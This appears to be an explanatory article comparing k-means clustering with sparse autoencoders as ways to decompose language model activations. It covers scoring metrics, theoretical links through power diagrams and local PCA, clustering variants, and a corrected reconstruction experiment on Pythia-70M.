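# K-means clusters and sparse autoencoder latents compared on language model activations

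## What the two methods do to an activation, and how they are scored

K-means clustering and sparse autoencoders both describe a language model's internal states, called activations, in simpler terms. K-means, which dates from the 1950s, sorts activations into groups and describes each one by the average of its group. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that describes each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, have relied heavily on SAEs since 2023. Some have also run k-means, or a close variant, on the same activations to see how much of an SAE's performance a much cruder method can match.

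A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Most of the studies take activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, because it carries everything the early layers pass on to the later ones. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that researchers often use for such experiments, this vector has 512 numbers.

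The numbers in an activation have no labels. Reading them one at a time mostly fails, because individual units in a network tend to respond to mixtures of things that have no visible connection. Researchers would like to break an activation into parts that a person can name and that together account for what the model does with the token.

The superposition hypothesis would explain the mess. It holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so it gives each feature a direction instead of its own coordinate. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere, but the interference stays tolerable as long as only a few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that a toy model represents features this way when they are sparse, and Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, describe the hope that SAEs can undo this superposition.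 *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) states the closely related linear representation hypothesis, that a model's hidden states decompose into a sparse sum of feature directions, $x \approx \sum_i a_i f_i$, with nearly all the $a_i$ equal to zero.

### K-means

K-means does not assume any sum. Given a collection of activations and a dictionary size $N$, it looks for $N$ regions $R_i$ and $N$ points $c_i$, the centroids, that minimise

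$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{x \in R_i} \|x - c_i\|^2 .$$

The usual algorithm starts from a guess at the centroids, then alternates between assigning every activation to its nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it. Neither step can raise the total squared distance, because reassignment never lengthens an activation's distance to its centroid, and the mean is the point with the smallest summed squared distance to a group. The algorithm stops when the assignments stop changing. It usually finds a good solution but not necessarily the best one, so the result depends somewhat on the starting guess. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of an activation is the centroid it is assigned to.

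### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation into a list of $N$ latent values that are mostly zero, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a vector. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

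ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its value in $z$. Training adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute latent values and $\lambda$ sets how hard the training pushes towards zeros.

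The penalty grows with the size of the active latents as well as their number, so it shrinks the reconstruction towards zero. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the top-k version, $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest. Its loss is the squared error alone, with no penalty. It also fixes L0, the average number of latents active per token, at $k$. They scaled the method to 16 million latents on GPT-4. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents went dead, meaning that they stopped activating entirely. Even with countermeasures, 7% did in the largest SAE, so the nominal dictionary size $N$ can overstate the number of latents an SAE uses.

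The two methods are closer than their descriptions suggest. Budd and colleagues write k-means as an autoencoder whose code is all zeros except for a single 1, marking the region, and whose decoder columns are the centroids; the squared error of this autoencoder is exactly the k-means objective. The encoder is familiar too. Since

$$\|x - c_i\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\left(x \cdot c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\|c_i\|^2\right),$$

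the nearest centroid is the one with the largest $x \cdot c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\|c_i\|^2$, which is a linear encoder with a bias, followed by top-1. What separates k-means from a top-k SAE is that its L0 is exactly 1 and that its one active unit has no volume control.

### One point, encoded twice

For the point $x = (3, 2)$ and three centroids at $(4, 1)$, $(1, 4)$ and $(-3, -3)$, the squared distances are 2, 8 and 61. K-means returns the nearest centroid, $(4, 1)$, with a squared error of 2.

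Consider a top-2 SAE with three latents and no biases. Its decoder directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$, and its encoder rows are $(1, 0)$, $(0.1, 0.9)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder differs slightly from the decoder, as it generally does in a trained SAE. The encoder computes 3, 2.1 and −3.4, and the SAE keeps the two largest. The reconstruction is $3 \cdot (1, 0) + 2.1 \cdot (0, 1) = (3, 2.1)$, with a squared error of 0.01.

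For the activation $(4, 1)$, the centroid is exactly right, while the SAE returns $(4, 1.3)$, an error of 0.09. K-means does very well on activations that cluster tightly around a common point, but it loses any variation within the cluster, so it reconstructs $(3, 2)$, $(4, 1)$ and $(5, 0)$ all as $(4, 1)$.

The toy example overstates the SAE's advantage, because two latents are enough to reach any point of a plane, while 32 latents reach only a small part of a 512-dimensional space. But an SAE's code does carry more information than a cluster label. With $N$ = 16,384, a cluster label carries 14 bits, while a top-32 SAE of the same size gives 32 labels and 32 real numbers. Experimenters usually compare the two methods at the same $N$, which does not equalize how much information each can carry about a token.

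### What a close result would mean

If an SAE can reconstruct an activation of 512 numbers from a hundred or so active latents with little loss, that seems to support superposition. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, at first considered this fairly solid evidence, but then raised the possibility in a forum post that activations simply form clusters and "all SAEs are doing is 'dataset clustering'". K-means is the natural check because it doesn't model activations as sums of features. If it scores as well as an SAE, then a good SAE score is weak evidence that activations are sums of sparse features.

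Better reconstruction by the SAE would be only limited evidence in its favor, because its code can carry much more information. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly, by placing latents densely throughout the space, and still be of no interest. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs. Such an autoencoder is roughly k-means with infinitely many clusters.

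### Scores for reconstruction

The plainest score is mean squared error, the average over $T$ activations of the squared distance between original and reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 .$$

Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and layers, so most authors report variance explained instead:

$$\mathrm{VE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

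where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Answering $\bar{x}$ every time, which is what k-means does with $N$ = 1, scores 0. Gao and colleagues report the fraction itself, without subtracting it from 1, as a normalised MSE.

This is the pooled definition: add up all the errors, add up all the variance, divide once. Another definition divides token by token and then averages:

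$$\mathrm{VE}_{\text{per-token}} = 1 - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} \frac{\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2} .$$

The formulas are not interchangeable, although they look similar. Suppose we have four activations, two far from the mean and two near it. K-means with three centroids gives each far point its own centroid and assigns both near points to one at the origin. An SAE reconstructs every activation at 80% of its length, the kind of shrinkage an L1 penalty produces.

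| Activation | Squared distance from mean | Squared error, k-means | Squared error, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| (−10, 0) | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| **Pooled variance explained** | | 1 − 2/202 = **0.990** | 1 − 8.08/202 = **0.960** |
| **Per-token variance explained** | | 1 − 2/4 = **0.500** | 1 − 0.16/4 = **0.960** |

K-means scores better than the sparse autoencoder under the pooled definition but much worse under the per-token one, even though the data and reconstructions are the same. The per-token score gives extra weight to activations close to the mean, and an activation almost equal to the mean can severely distort it because the denominator is nearly zero.

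Software has used both definitions. Heimersheim reported that the code of SAEBench and of the SAE library SAELens computed the per-token version, which sums over the coordinates of each vector, divides, and then averages over tokens. Across the SAEs that Heimersheim plotted, the two definitions were roughly proportional, with a ratio that changed from one layer to the next, so SAEs can still be ranked if the same definition is used throughout. Comparing SAE scores from a public database with a separately computed k-means score may be misleading because the definitions may differ, as Heimersheim found in a first comparison on Pythia-70M.

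Some people compute the pooled score for each coordinate separately and average the results. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the errors in the numerator instead of their squared size, so a reconstruction that missed every activation by the same vector would score a perfect 1. Forgetting to subtract $\bar{x}$ in the denominator can also inflate the score. Shifting the four activations in the table and their centroids by $(0, 20)$ leaves the total k-means error at 2, but raises the uncentred denominator from 202 to 1,802 and the score from 0.990 to 0.999.

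### A few enormous activations

The pooled score has its own weakness, which matters in practice, because a few activations far from the mean can dominate it. If 999 of 1,000 activations lie at a squared distance of 1 from the mean and one lies at a squared distance of 10,000, a method that reconstructs the outlier perfectly and returns the mean for the rest scores 1 − 999/10,999, or 0.91, even though it captures nothing about 99.9% of the tokens.

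Language models really do produce such giants. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes "massive activations" that often exceed the typical scale by several orders of magnitude and occur in only a small number of tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out what they do to SAE scores. They trained top-k SAEs with 64 active latents on ten models and split the variance into the part along the first principal component, the single direction in which the activations vary most, and the part outside it. If $w_1$ is the share of variance along that direction, the unexplained fraction $U = 1 - \mathrm{VE}$ splits in the same way:

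$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\, U_{\text{along}} + (1 - w_1)\, U_{\text{outside}} .$$

In the middle layers of these models, the dominant direction's share of the variance, $w_1$, ranged from 70% to 99.9%. The SAEs reconstructed that direction almost exactly, so the total unexplained fraction was only slightly more than $(1 - w_1)\,U_{\text{outside}}$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside the dominant direction. The SAE failed to explain 33% of that remainder, which is about 0.04% of the total variance, so its headline score was 99.96%.

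Delisle and Tan did not test clusters, but the same arithmetic applies to them, perhaps more strongly. Earlier work found that the values of massive activations hardly depend on the input, so the massive activations in a model probably lie close together. If they do, a single centroid placed among them would account for most of the total variance, and K-means could score well with only one useful cluster.

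How much this affects a study depends on its preprocessing, so a variance-explained figure means little unless the preprocessing is known. Massive activations often occur at the first position of a text, and leaving that position out cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Karvonen and colleagues mask the special beginning-of-text and end-of-text tokens in all their evaluations. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before computing any error, which entirely removes the extra weight that very large activations would otherwise have.

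### Scores for the model's behaviour

Squared error treats all directions alike, but a small error in a direction that later layers depend on can do more harm than a large one in a direction they ignore. Gao and colleagues saw a version of this within their own SAEs, where top-k SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions did at the same MSE. Splicing tests for this harm by replacing the activation with its reconstruction partway through the computation and running the rest of the model.

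The usual measure of harm is cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered puts the result on a scale:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} .$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. If these losses are 3, 3.45 and 12, the score is (12 − 3.45)/(12 − 3), or 0.95. Setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

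KL divergence compares the spliced model with the intact model directly, and the text's actual next token plays no part. If $P$ is the intact model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ the spliced model's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

averaged over positions, with 0 for perfect agreement. It catches changes that the loss misses. Say the intact model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the text continues with the 0.5 token. The loss has not moved at all. The KL divergence is 0.42 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), because the splice has swapped the model's other two expectations.

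### Scores for interpretability

A dictionary can score very well on all of these measures even if no person could make sense of it. Reading thousands of latents by hand is slow, so researchers use language models to interpret them, which is called automated interpretability. One model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short explanation of it. A second model, or the same one in a fresh prompt, uses the explanation to make predictions, and the score measures how good those predictions are.

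In the older version, simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. Gao and colleagues object that this rewards explanations that are too broad. In their example, a unit activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every instance of "stop" still gets a high score. This bias complicates any comparison with clusters because it would favor a method that only detects which word is present.

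Detection is easier for the judge, which only has to identify the passages that activate the latent. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, GPT-4o mini writes the explanation from passages with the activating tokens highlighted. The judge then sees fourteen shuffled passages without highlighting: two on which the latent was most active, two sampled in proportion to activation strength, and ten drawn at random. The score is the judge's accuracy over a sample of 1,000 latents. Detection can be adapted to clusters fairly easily because, although a cluster has no activation strengths, the judge can look for passages that contain a member of the cluster.

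If none of the random passages happened to activate the latent, a judge who answered "no" to all fourteen passages would be right about ten of them and score 0.71. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and got an average of 0.839. Much of that score could be reached by always answering "no". The five runs differed only in their random seed, and from their spread Chanin calculated that two single-run scores have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

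That margin covers only random variation within a fixed procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the procedure across four scoring methods and two models, and found that pipeline choices dominated the variance of the scores. Comparing an interpretability score for clusters from one paper with a score for SAE latents from another is therefore not very informative, even when the scores have the same name.

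## What theory predicts, and which clustering methods have been tested

K-means and SAEs both divide the space of activations into regions. K-means reconstructs every activation in a region, or cluster, as the same point, whereas an SAE's reconstruction varies with the activation inside each region. Budd and colleagues start from the shared division into regions and work out how accurate each kind of method can be in principle.

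### The regions of a sparse autoencoder

Suppose we know which latents an activation switches on, and call that set $S$. The other latents add nothing, so the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \in S} (w_i \cdot x + b_i)\, d_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is latent $i$'s row of the encoder, $b_i$ its encoder bias and $d_i$ its decoder direction. This is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The same map applies to every activation that switches on the same set $S$, and those activations fill a convex region with flat sides. On the far side of a border another set of latents is active, and another affine map applies. An SAE is therefore a piecewise affine map. With top-k the reconstruction can jump at a border, while with ReLU it is continuous, because a latent's value has already reached zero where it switches off.

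For top-k SAEs, Budd and colleagues identify the regions exactly. K-means divides space by nearest centre, which gives a Voronoi diagram. A power diagram is a Voronoi diagram with weights: each centre $\mu_i$ has a weight $\alpha_i$, and a point belongs to the centre with the smallest $\|x - \mu_i\|^2 - \alpha_i$, so raising a centre's weight enlarges its region. There is also a version of order $k$, in which two points share a region if they have the same $k$ best centres. The regions of a top-k SAE are always of this last kind. The centres are the encoder rows, and the weights are $\alpha_i = 2b_i + \|w_i\|^2$, because

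$$\|x - w_i\|^2 - \alpha_i = \|x\|^2 - 2\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i) ,$$

so the smallest weighted distance goes with the largest latent value. In the toy SAE of the previous section, the point $(3, 2)$ gave latent values of 3, 2.1 and −3.4. The weighted distances are 7, 8.8 and 19.8, and the two smallest belong to the two latents that the SAE keeps. The converse also holds: every power diagram of order $k$ gives the regions of some top-k SAE.

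K-means with $N$ = 16,384 has 16,384 regions. A top-32 SAE of the same size has one region for each possible choice of 32 latents, about $10^{99}$, although the activations in any data set fall in only a tiny share of them. Training cannot shape these regions independently, because the same 16,384 encoder rows and biases determine them all.

K-means is the piecewise constant case, in which all weights are equal and each region maps to a single point. Budd and colleagues call this the "k-means autoencoder".

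### The most accurate map of this kind

An SAE has to build all its reconstructions out of one shared list of directions. Budd and colleagues asked what the best piecewise affine autoencoder would look like without that restriction, if every region $R_i$ could have its own constant and its own $r_i$ directions. For any given set of regions, they prove that the lowest squared error comes from

$$G(x) = \bar{x}_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{r_i} \big(u_{i\ell} \cdot (x - \bar{x}_i)\big)\, u_{i\ell} \qquad \text{for } x \in R_i ,$$

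where $\bar{x}_i$ is the mean of the activations in the region and $u_{i1}, u_{i2}, \dots$ are their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. The map goes to the region's centroid and then corrects for the main ways in which members of that region differ from it. The second step is a local principal component analysis, or local PCA.

The error that remains is the variance along the directions left out. If region $i$ holds $n_i$ activations with variances $s_{i1} \geq s_{i2} \geq \dots$ along its principal components, the total squared error is

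$$\sum_i n_i \sum_{\ell > r_i} s_{i\ell} .$$

This is the k-means objective when every $r_i$ is zero, and the error of ordinary PCA when there is only one region. If each nonzero number in the code adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$, the best $r_i$ is the number of components in region $i$ whose variance exceeds $\lambda$, so a region where activations vary in many directions gets a longer code.

The points $(3, 2)$, $(4, 1)$ and $(5, 0)$, which k-means merged into one cluster in the previous section, show the gain from adding local directions. They lie on a line, so the centroid plus one local direction reconstructs all three exactly. The best regions also differ slightly from those of k-means, because a long thin cloud can stay whole if a local direction runs along it, while k-means would have to split it.

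In the best piecewise affine map, the first number in the code means unrelated things in different regions, so no single explanation fits it. An SAE latent, by contrast, adds the same direction wherever it is active. Budd and colleagues therefore describe SAEs as less accurate than this map but easier to interpret.

The theorem does not penalize local PCA for using more regions. It guarantees that local PCA matches or beats an SAE if local PCA can use the SAE's own regions. For the top-32 SAE above, that would mean up to $10^{99}$ regions, each with its own mean and directions. The theorem therefore does not show that local PCA with a few thousand regions beats an SAE with a few thousand latents.

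Budd and colleagues also ran a small experiment on 100 points in the plane. Forty lay along a noisy horizontal line, 30 in a small square and 30 along a noisy diagonal. They fitted k-means with three clusters, then added one local principal direction to each cluster (local PCA), and compared both methods with top-1 and top-3 SAEs with 80 latents. K-means had the highest mean squared error, followed by the SAEs and then local PCA. They expected this order, but the set-up favours it. Two of the three groups are lines, which one local direction fits almost perfectly, and k-means had only three centroids, while the SAEs had 80 latents. With 80 centroids for 100 points, k-means could have reconstructed at least 60 of them exactly.

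### Why k-means is not simply a top-1 SAE

Budd and colleagues say that SAEs generalise the k-means autoencoder, but an SAE with one active latent is not quite equivalent to k-means. The output of a top-1 SAE is $b_{\text{dec}} + (w_i \cdot x + b_i)\, d_i$, which moves along a line as the activation varies within its region, while k-means returns a fixed point. The latent's value would be constant only if its encoder row $w_i$ were zero, and then it could not indicate how close the activation was.

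An SAE with encoder biases can still come as close to k-means as we like. Set $w_i = c_i$, $b_i = B - \tfrac{1}{2}\|c_i\|^2$ and $d_i = c_i / B$ for some large number $B$, with no decoder bias. Adding the same $B$ to every bias does not change which latent wins, so the regions are those of k-means, and the output is

$$\left(1 + \frac{x \cdot c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\|c_i\|^2}{B}\right) c_i ,$$

which approaches $c_i$ as $B$ grows. For the point $(3, 2)$ and the centroid $(4, 1)$, taking $B$ = 1,000 gives $(4.022, 1.0055)$.

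Training has little reason to settle on a fixed amplitude, because varying it can reduce the reconstruction error. The point nearest to $x$ on the line through the origin and the centroid is at least as near as the centroid itself. For $(3, 2)$, choosing that point lowers the squared error from 2 to about 1.47. Keeping the k-means regions but fitting an amplitude for each token therefore cannot make the reconstruction worse, but the code then contains a real number as well as a label. Scores from this hybrid or from a trained top-1 SAE are not k-means scores.

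### An older link through sparse coding

Signal-processing researchers connected clustering with sparse sums long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) presented an algorithm that learns a dictionary of prototype signals, called atoms, so that a sum of a few atoms describes each signal. Like k-means, it alternates between two steps. The first step keeps the atoms fixed and finds a sparse code for each signal, often by matching pursuit, which picks the atom that best matches the signal, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder. The second step updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it collects the signals that use it, subtracts the other atoms' contributions, and replaces the atom with the single direction that best fits the remainders.

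If we allow only one atom per signal and fix its coefficient at 1, the first step finds the nearest atom and the second takes the mean of the signals assigned to each atom, which is k-means. Letting the coefficient vary gives something like a top-1 SAE, and allowing more atoms gives the sparse sums that SAEs use.

K-SVD was too slow for language model activations until Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, reworked it to run in batches. Their version learned 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million activations of Gemma-2-2B in about eight minutes, and they estimate that the original algorithm would have taken more than 30 days. The dictionaries were broadly competitive with SAEs on five of six SAEBench measures but did worse on the sixth, automated interpretability.

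K-means and SAEs differ in both how they are fitted and what they return. K-means alternates between exact steps and returns one centroid per activation, while an SAE is trained by gradient descent and returns a sum. K-SVD alternates like k-means but returns a sum, and it scores much like an SAE. If k-means does worse than an SAE on the same activations, the likelier cause is therefore its use of a single centroid per activation rather than the way it is fitted.

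### How many centroids a sum needs

Suppose an activation is the sum of three parts, one for each of three independent attributes with ten possible values each. An SAE can give each value its own latent, so it needs 30 latents, with three active at a time. K-means needs a centroid for every combination of values, or 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 centroids. In general, for $m$ attributes with $v$ values each, an SAE needs $mv$ latents and k-means needs $v^m$ centroids.

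K-means can still score well with far fewer clusters. Suppose the three parts vary in perpendicular directions, and the first attribute accounts for 60% of the variance, the second for 30% and the third for 10%.

| Centroids | What they separate | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | first attribute | 60% |
| 100 | first and second | 90% |
| 1,000 | all three | 100% |

One hundred centroids explain 90% of the variance but carry no information about the third attribute. Clustering can therefore score high on reconstruction and still miss a feature completely if that feature accounts for little of the variance. One thousand centroids reconstruct everything, but no single centroid represents a value of the third attribute, so finding a value means grouping the 100 centroids that share it.

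The argument depends on the attributes being independent, and in real text they often aren't. For example, a word largely determines its part of speech and language. If only 50 of the 1,000 combinations occur, 50 centroids are enough. Needing 1,000 centroids is therefore the worst case for k-means, and how far real activations are from it is an empirical question.

### The heaviest features come first

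Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes a similar argument about clusters of real activations. Two activations lie close together when they agree on their most heavily weighted features, so a coarse region collects activations that share their heaviest feature. In Rumbelow's example, the activation at a colour word has a large weight on the colour, a smaller one on the language of the sentence and the smallest on the word's grammatical role. Coarse clustering might produce one region per colour, with French and English words together. Finer clustering would split each colour by language and then by role, multiplying the number of regions each time. No region would represent "French" alone. A feature that is always lighter than its companions gets its own regions only after all the heavier features have been separated.

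Rumbelow tested this on Gemma-2-2B with exemplar partitioning (EP), a clustering method that forms each region around an observed activation. Each of the 300 prompts was a number, a colour in brackets and a second colour, such as "40 (blue) red". The prompts used three colours, with 50 prompts for each of the six ordered pairs of different colours. Rumbelow took the layer 12 activation at each prompt's last token and clustered these activations at several resolutions. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the regions match a known grouping, with 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random one.

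| Regions | Match with final colour | Match with colour pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 0.821 |
| 7 | 0.558 | 0.988 |
| 9 | 0.529 | 0.952 |
| 29 | 0.213 | 0.463 |

With three regions, the clustering followed the final colour perfectly and ignored the one in brackets. With seven, it nearly reproduced the six pairs, and a separate search found a setting with exactly six regions. At finer resolutions, it split the pairs. No resolution produced a region for a bracketed colour regardless of the final colour. In a second version with 200 prompts, yellow appeared only in brackets. Yellow had no region of its own, but at a finer resolution its presence split both the red and blue regions.

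The information about the bracketed colour was still present at the coarse setting. An activation's nearest region was always the one for its final colour, the second-nearest was the one for the colour in brackets, and the third-nearest was the one for the colour missing from the prompt. Keeping only the nearest region discards this information, and so does k-means, whose code is also a single label. K-means should also separate features in much the same order, since separating the largest differences reduces squared error the most. However, the toy example is an easy case, because it has two attributes and three colours, and six regions cover every combination.

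### Four relatives of k-means

Few experiments compare plain k-means with an SAE. Much of the evidence comes from k-means variants that change the preprocessing, how regions form or what the code contains, and each change affects what we can conclude about k-means itself.

**PCA followed by k-means.** People often use PCA to reduce the data to its leading components before running k-means, which leaves L0 at 1. A variant with a larger L0 keeps the coordinates along the first $q$ principal components as real numbers, subtracts that part from each activation and runs k-means on the remainder. The reconstruction is the sum of the PCA part and the centroid, so its L0 is $q + 1$. This hybrid is a sensible baseline for an SAE with many active latents, but its score is weak evidence about plain k-means, which lacks directions shared by all tokens, such as the principal components. Where one direction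 carries most of the variance, the first component alone would account for most of the hybrid's score.

**Recursive binary k-means.** *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* describes a tree of clusters built from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 20. The procedure takes a random sample of one million activations, subtracts their mean and scales each to length 1. Ordinary k-means divides the sample into 64 clusters, which form the first level of the tree. K-means then splits each cluster in two, using only the activations in that cluster, and four more rounds of splitting produce 2,048 clusters. Finally, the procedure assigns each of nearly 25 million activations to the nearest of the 2,048 centroids.

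The tree makes the clusters easier to browse, since a cluster of nouns can split into physical things and abstract ones, and then into objects and spaces. But the splits don't always make sense. In the cluster of verbs, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared on both sides of the first split.

The first level of this tree is plain k-means on rescaled activations, so its results carry over almost directly. The deeper levels are an approximation that takes less compute. The procedure never revises cluster borders set at earlier levels, and it gives every first-level cluster 32 leaves, regardless of how much the cluster varies. The best flat k-means solution with 2,048 clusters cannot have a higher squared error than the tree on the same data, because the tree's leaves are one possible solution. Rescaling also removes differences in length, so the centroids describe an activation's direction from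 the mean but not its distance.

**Exemplar partitioning.** Rumbelow's method is a form of leader clustering, which builds its regions in a single pass:

1. Take a sample of activations, estimate a common centre from it, and subtract that centre from every activation before scaling it to length 1.
2. Measure the distances between pairs in the sample, using the angle between activations. The distance threshold is the $p$-th percentile of these, so a smaller $p$ gives smaller regions.
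3. Go through the activations in order. If one lies within the threshold of an existing exemplar, it joins the region of the nearest. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar.
4. Stop when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplar.

The user chooses the threshold instead of $N$. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, $p$ = 10 gave 203 regions and $p$ = 1 gave 20,295.

An exemplar never moves. Rumbelow found that using the running mean of each region instead often produced regions that drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the activations. But fixed exemplars make the result depend on the order of the data. With points at 0, 2 and 3 on a line and a threshold of 2, the method creates two regions if the points arrive in the order 0, 3, 2, but only one if 2 arrives first. Rumbelow rebuilt the dictionaries with five different orders and matched up their regions. Regions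 in the top fifth by a stability statistic had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom fifth.

Like k-means, EP gives each activation one label, which is the feature that matters most here. K-means places centroids to reduce total squared error, while EP opens a region wherever an activation is far enough from every exemplar, even if no other activation falls there. Because EP does not minimise reconstruction error, a poor reconstruction score for EP would not show that k-means does badly at the same $N$. Rumbelow's reconstruction tests also keep an amplitude, using the length of the centred activation's projection on the winning direction as the code, as in a top-1 SAE, whereas the classification tests use a code of 1.

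**Mixtures of factor analysers.** A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) comes closest to the local PCA in the theorem of Budd and colleagues. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The model treats each activation as if it came from one of $N$ components:

$$x = \mu_j + W_j z + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the centre of component $j$, the ten columns of $W_j$ are its own directions of variation, $z$ is how far the activation moves along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Shafran and colleagues ran k-means on a random sample of four million activations and used the centroids as starting values for $\mu_j$. They then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent on 100 million activations to maximize the probability of those activations under the model. Assignment is soft, meaning that each component's share of an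 activation equals the probability that the activation came from it.

An MFA code therefore contains a region and ten real numbers, and the dictionary holds eleven vectors for each component. With 8,000 components that makes 88,000 vectors, so matching the number of MFA components to the number of SAE latents gives the MFA a much larger dictionary. The MFA's centres are not exactly k-means centroids, since training can move them. An activation that lies along a component's directions may also belong to that component even if another centre is nearer.

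Results for the full MFA don't necessarily apply to k-means, but in one test on Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues also used the centres without the local directions. They measured whether changing selected parts of an activation changed a specific piece of information that the model was using. For facts about a place, the centres alone did about as well as the full MFA. Accuracy was 86% for the centres and 85.7% for the full MFA on the place's continent, 64% for both on its language, and 59% and 60% on its country. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions. Plain k-means might do about as well on the facts, although its centroids don't get the later training that the MFA centres do. It would probably do poorly on the multiple-choice task, because the information lies in differences within a region, which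 a centroid averages away.

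## Reconstruction error measured side by side

Heimersheim suspected that SAEs might only be clustering the data and ran a weekend experiment comparing plain k-means with SAEs of the same size. Heimersheim posted the results as a forum comment in early 2025 and corrected them after other researchers found errors. The published code (Heimersheim, 2025) dates from 11 February or earlier, about a month before the SAEBench paper appeared.

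### K-means on Pythia-70M

Heimersheim collected activations from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, after layers 3 and 4, as the model processed 128-token passages from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. K-means was run with 4,096 and 16,384 clusters, once on 100,000 activations and once on one million. The published code computes the k-means scores on a separate set of 100,000 activations. Heimersheim compared them with scores for the SAEBench SAEs for the same model, layers and dictionary sizes, taken from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs.

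With 16,384 clusters, a sample of 100,000 activations has about six per cluster, while a sample of a million has about 61. A centroid averaged over $n$ activations differs randomly from the cluster's true mean. If we hold the regions fixed, this raises the expected squared error on new activations by a factor of about $1 + 1/n$. The increase is about 16% with six activations per cluster and under 2% with 61, so the larger sample tests k-means more fairly.

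The code may slightly favour k-means because it shuffles all the activations before splitting them into training and test sets, so both sets contain tokens from the same passages. Names and topics recur within a passage, which makes the test activations somewhat easier to match than activations from new text.

### The first result and its errors

Heimersheim initially reported that k-means explained up to 90% of the variance with a single active unit per token, and that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it.

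This was hard to believe because, with suitable weights, even a top-1 SAE can come as close to k-means as we like, yet top-k SAEs with 20 active latents were doing much worse than k-means. In forum replies collected in *All of Josh Engels's Comments + Replies*, the interpretability researcher Josh Engels described trying to reproduce the Pythia result and getting only 60%. Engels then noticed that Heimersheim's code did not subtract the mean when it computed the total variance.

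Heimersheim reran the calculation. These are the scores for k-means trained on one million activations:

| Layer | N | Variance explained, mean not subtracted | Variance explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 16,384 | 90.2% | 87.4% |
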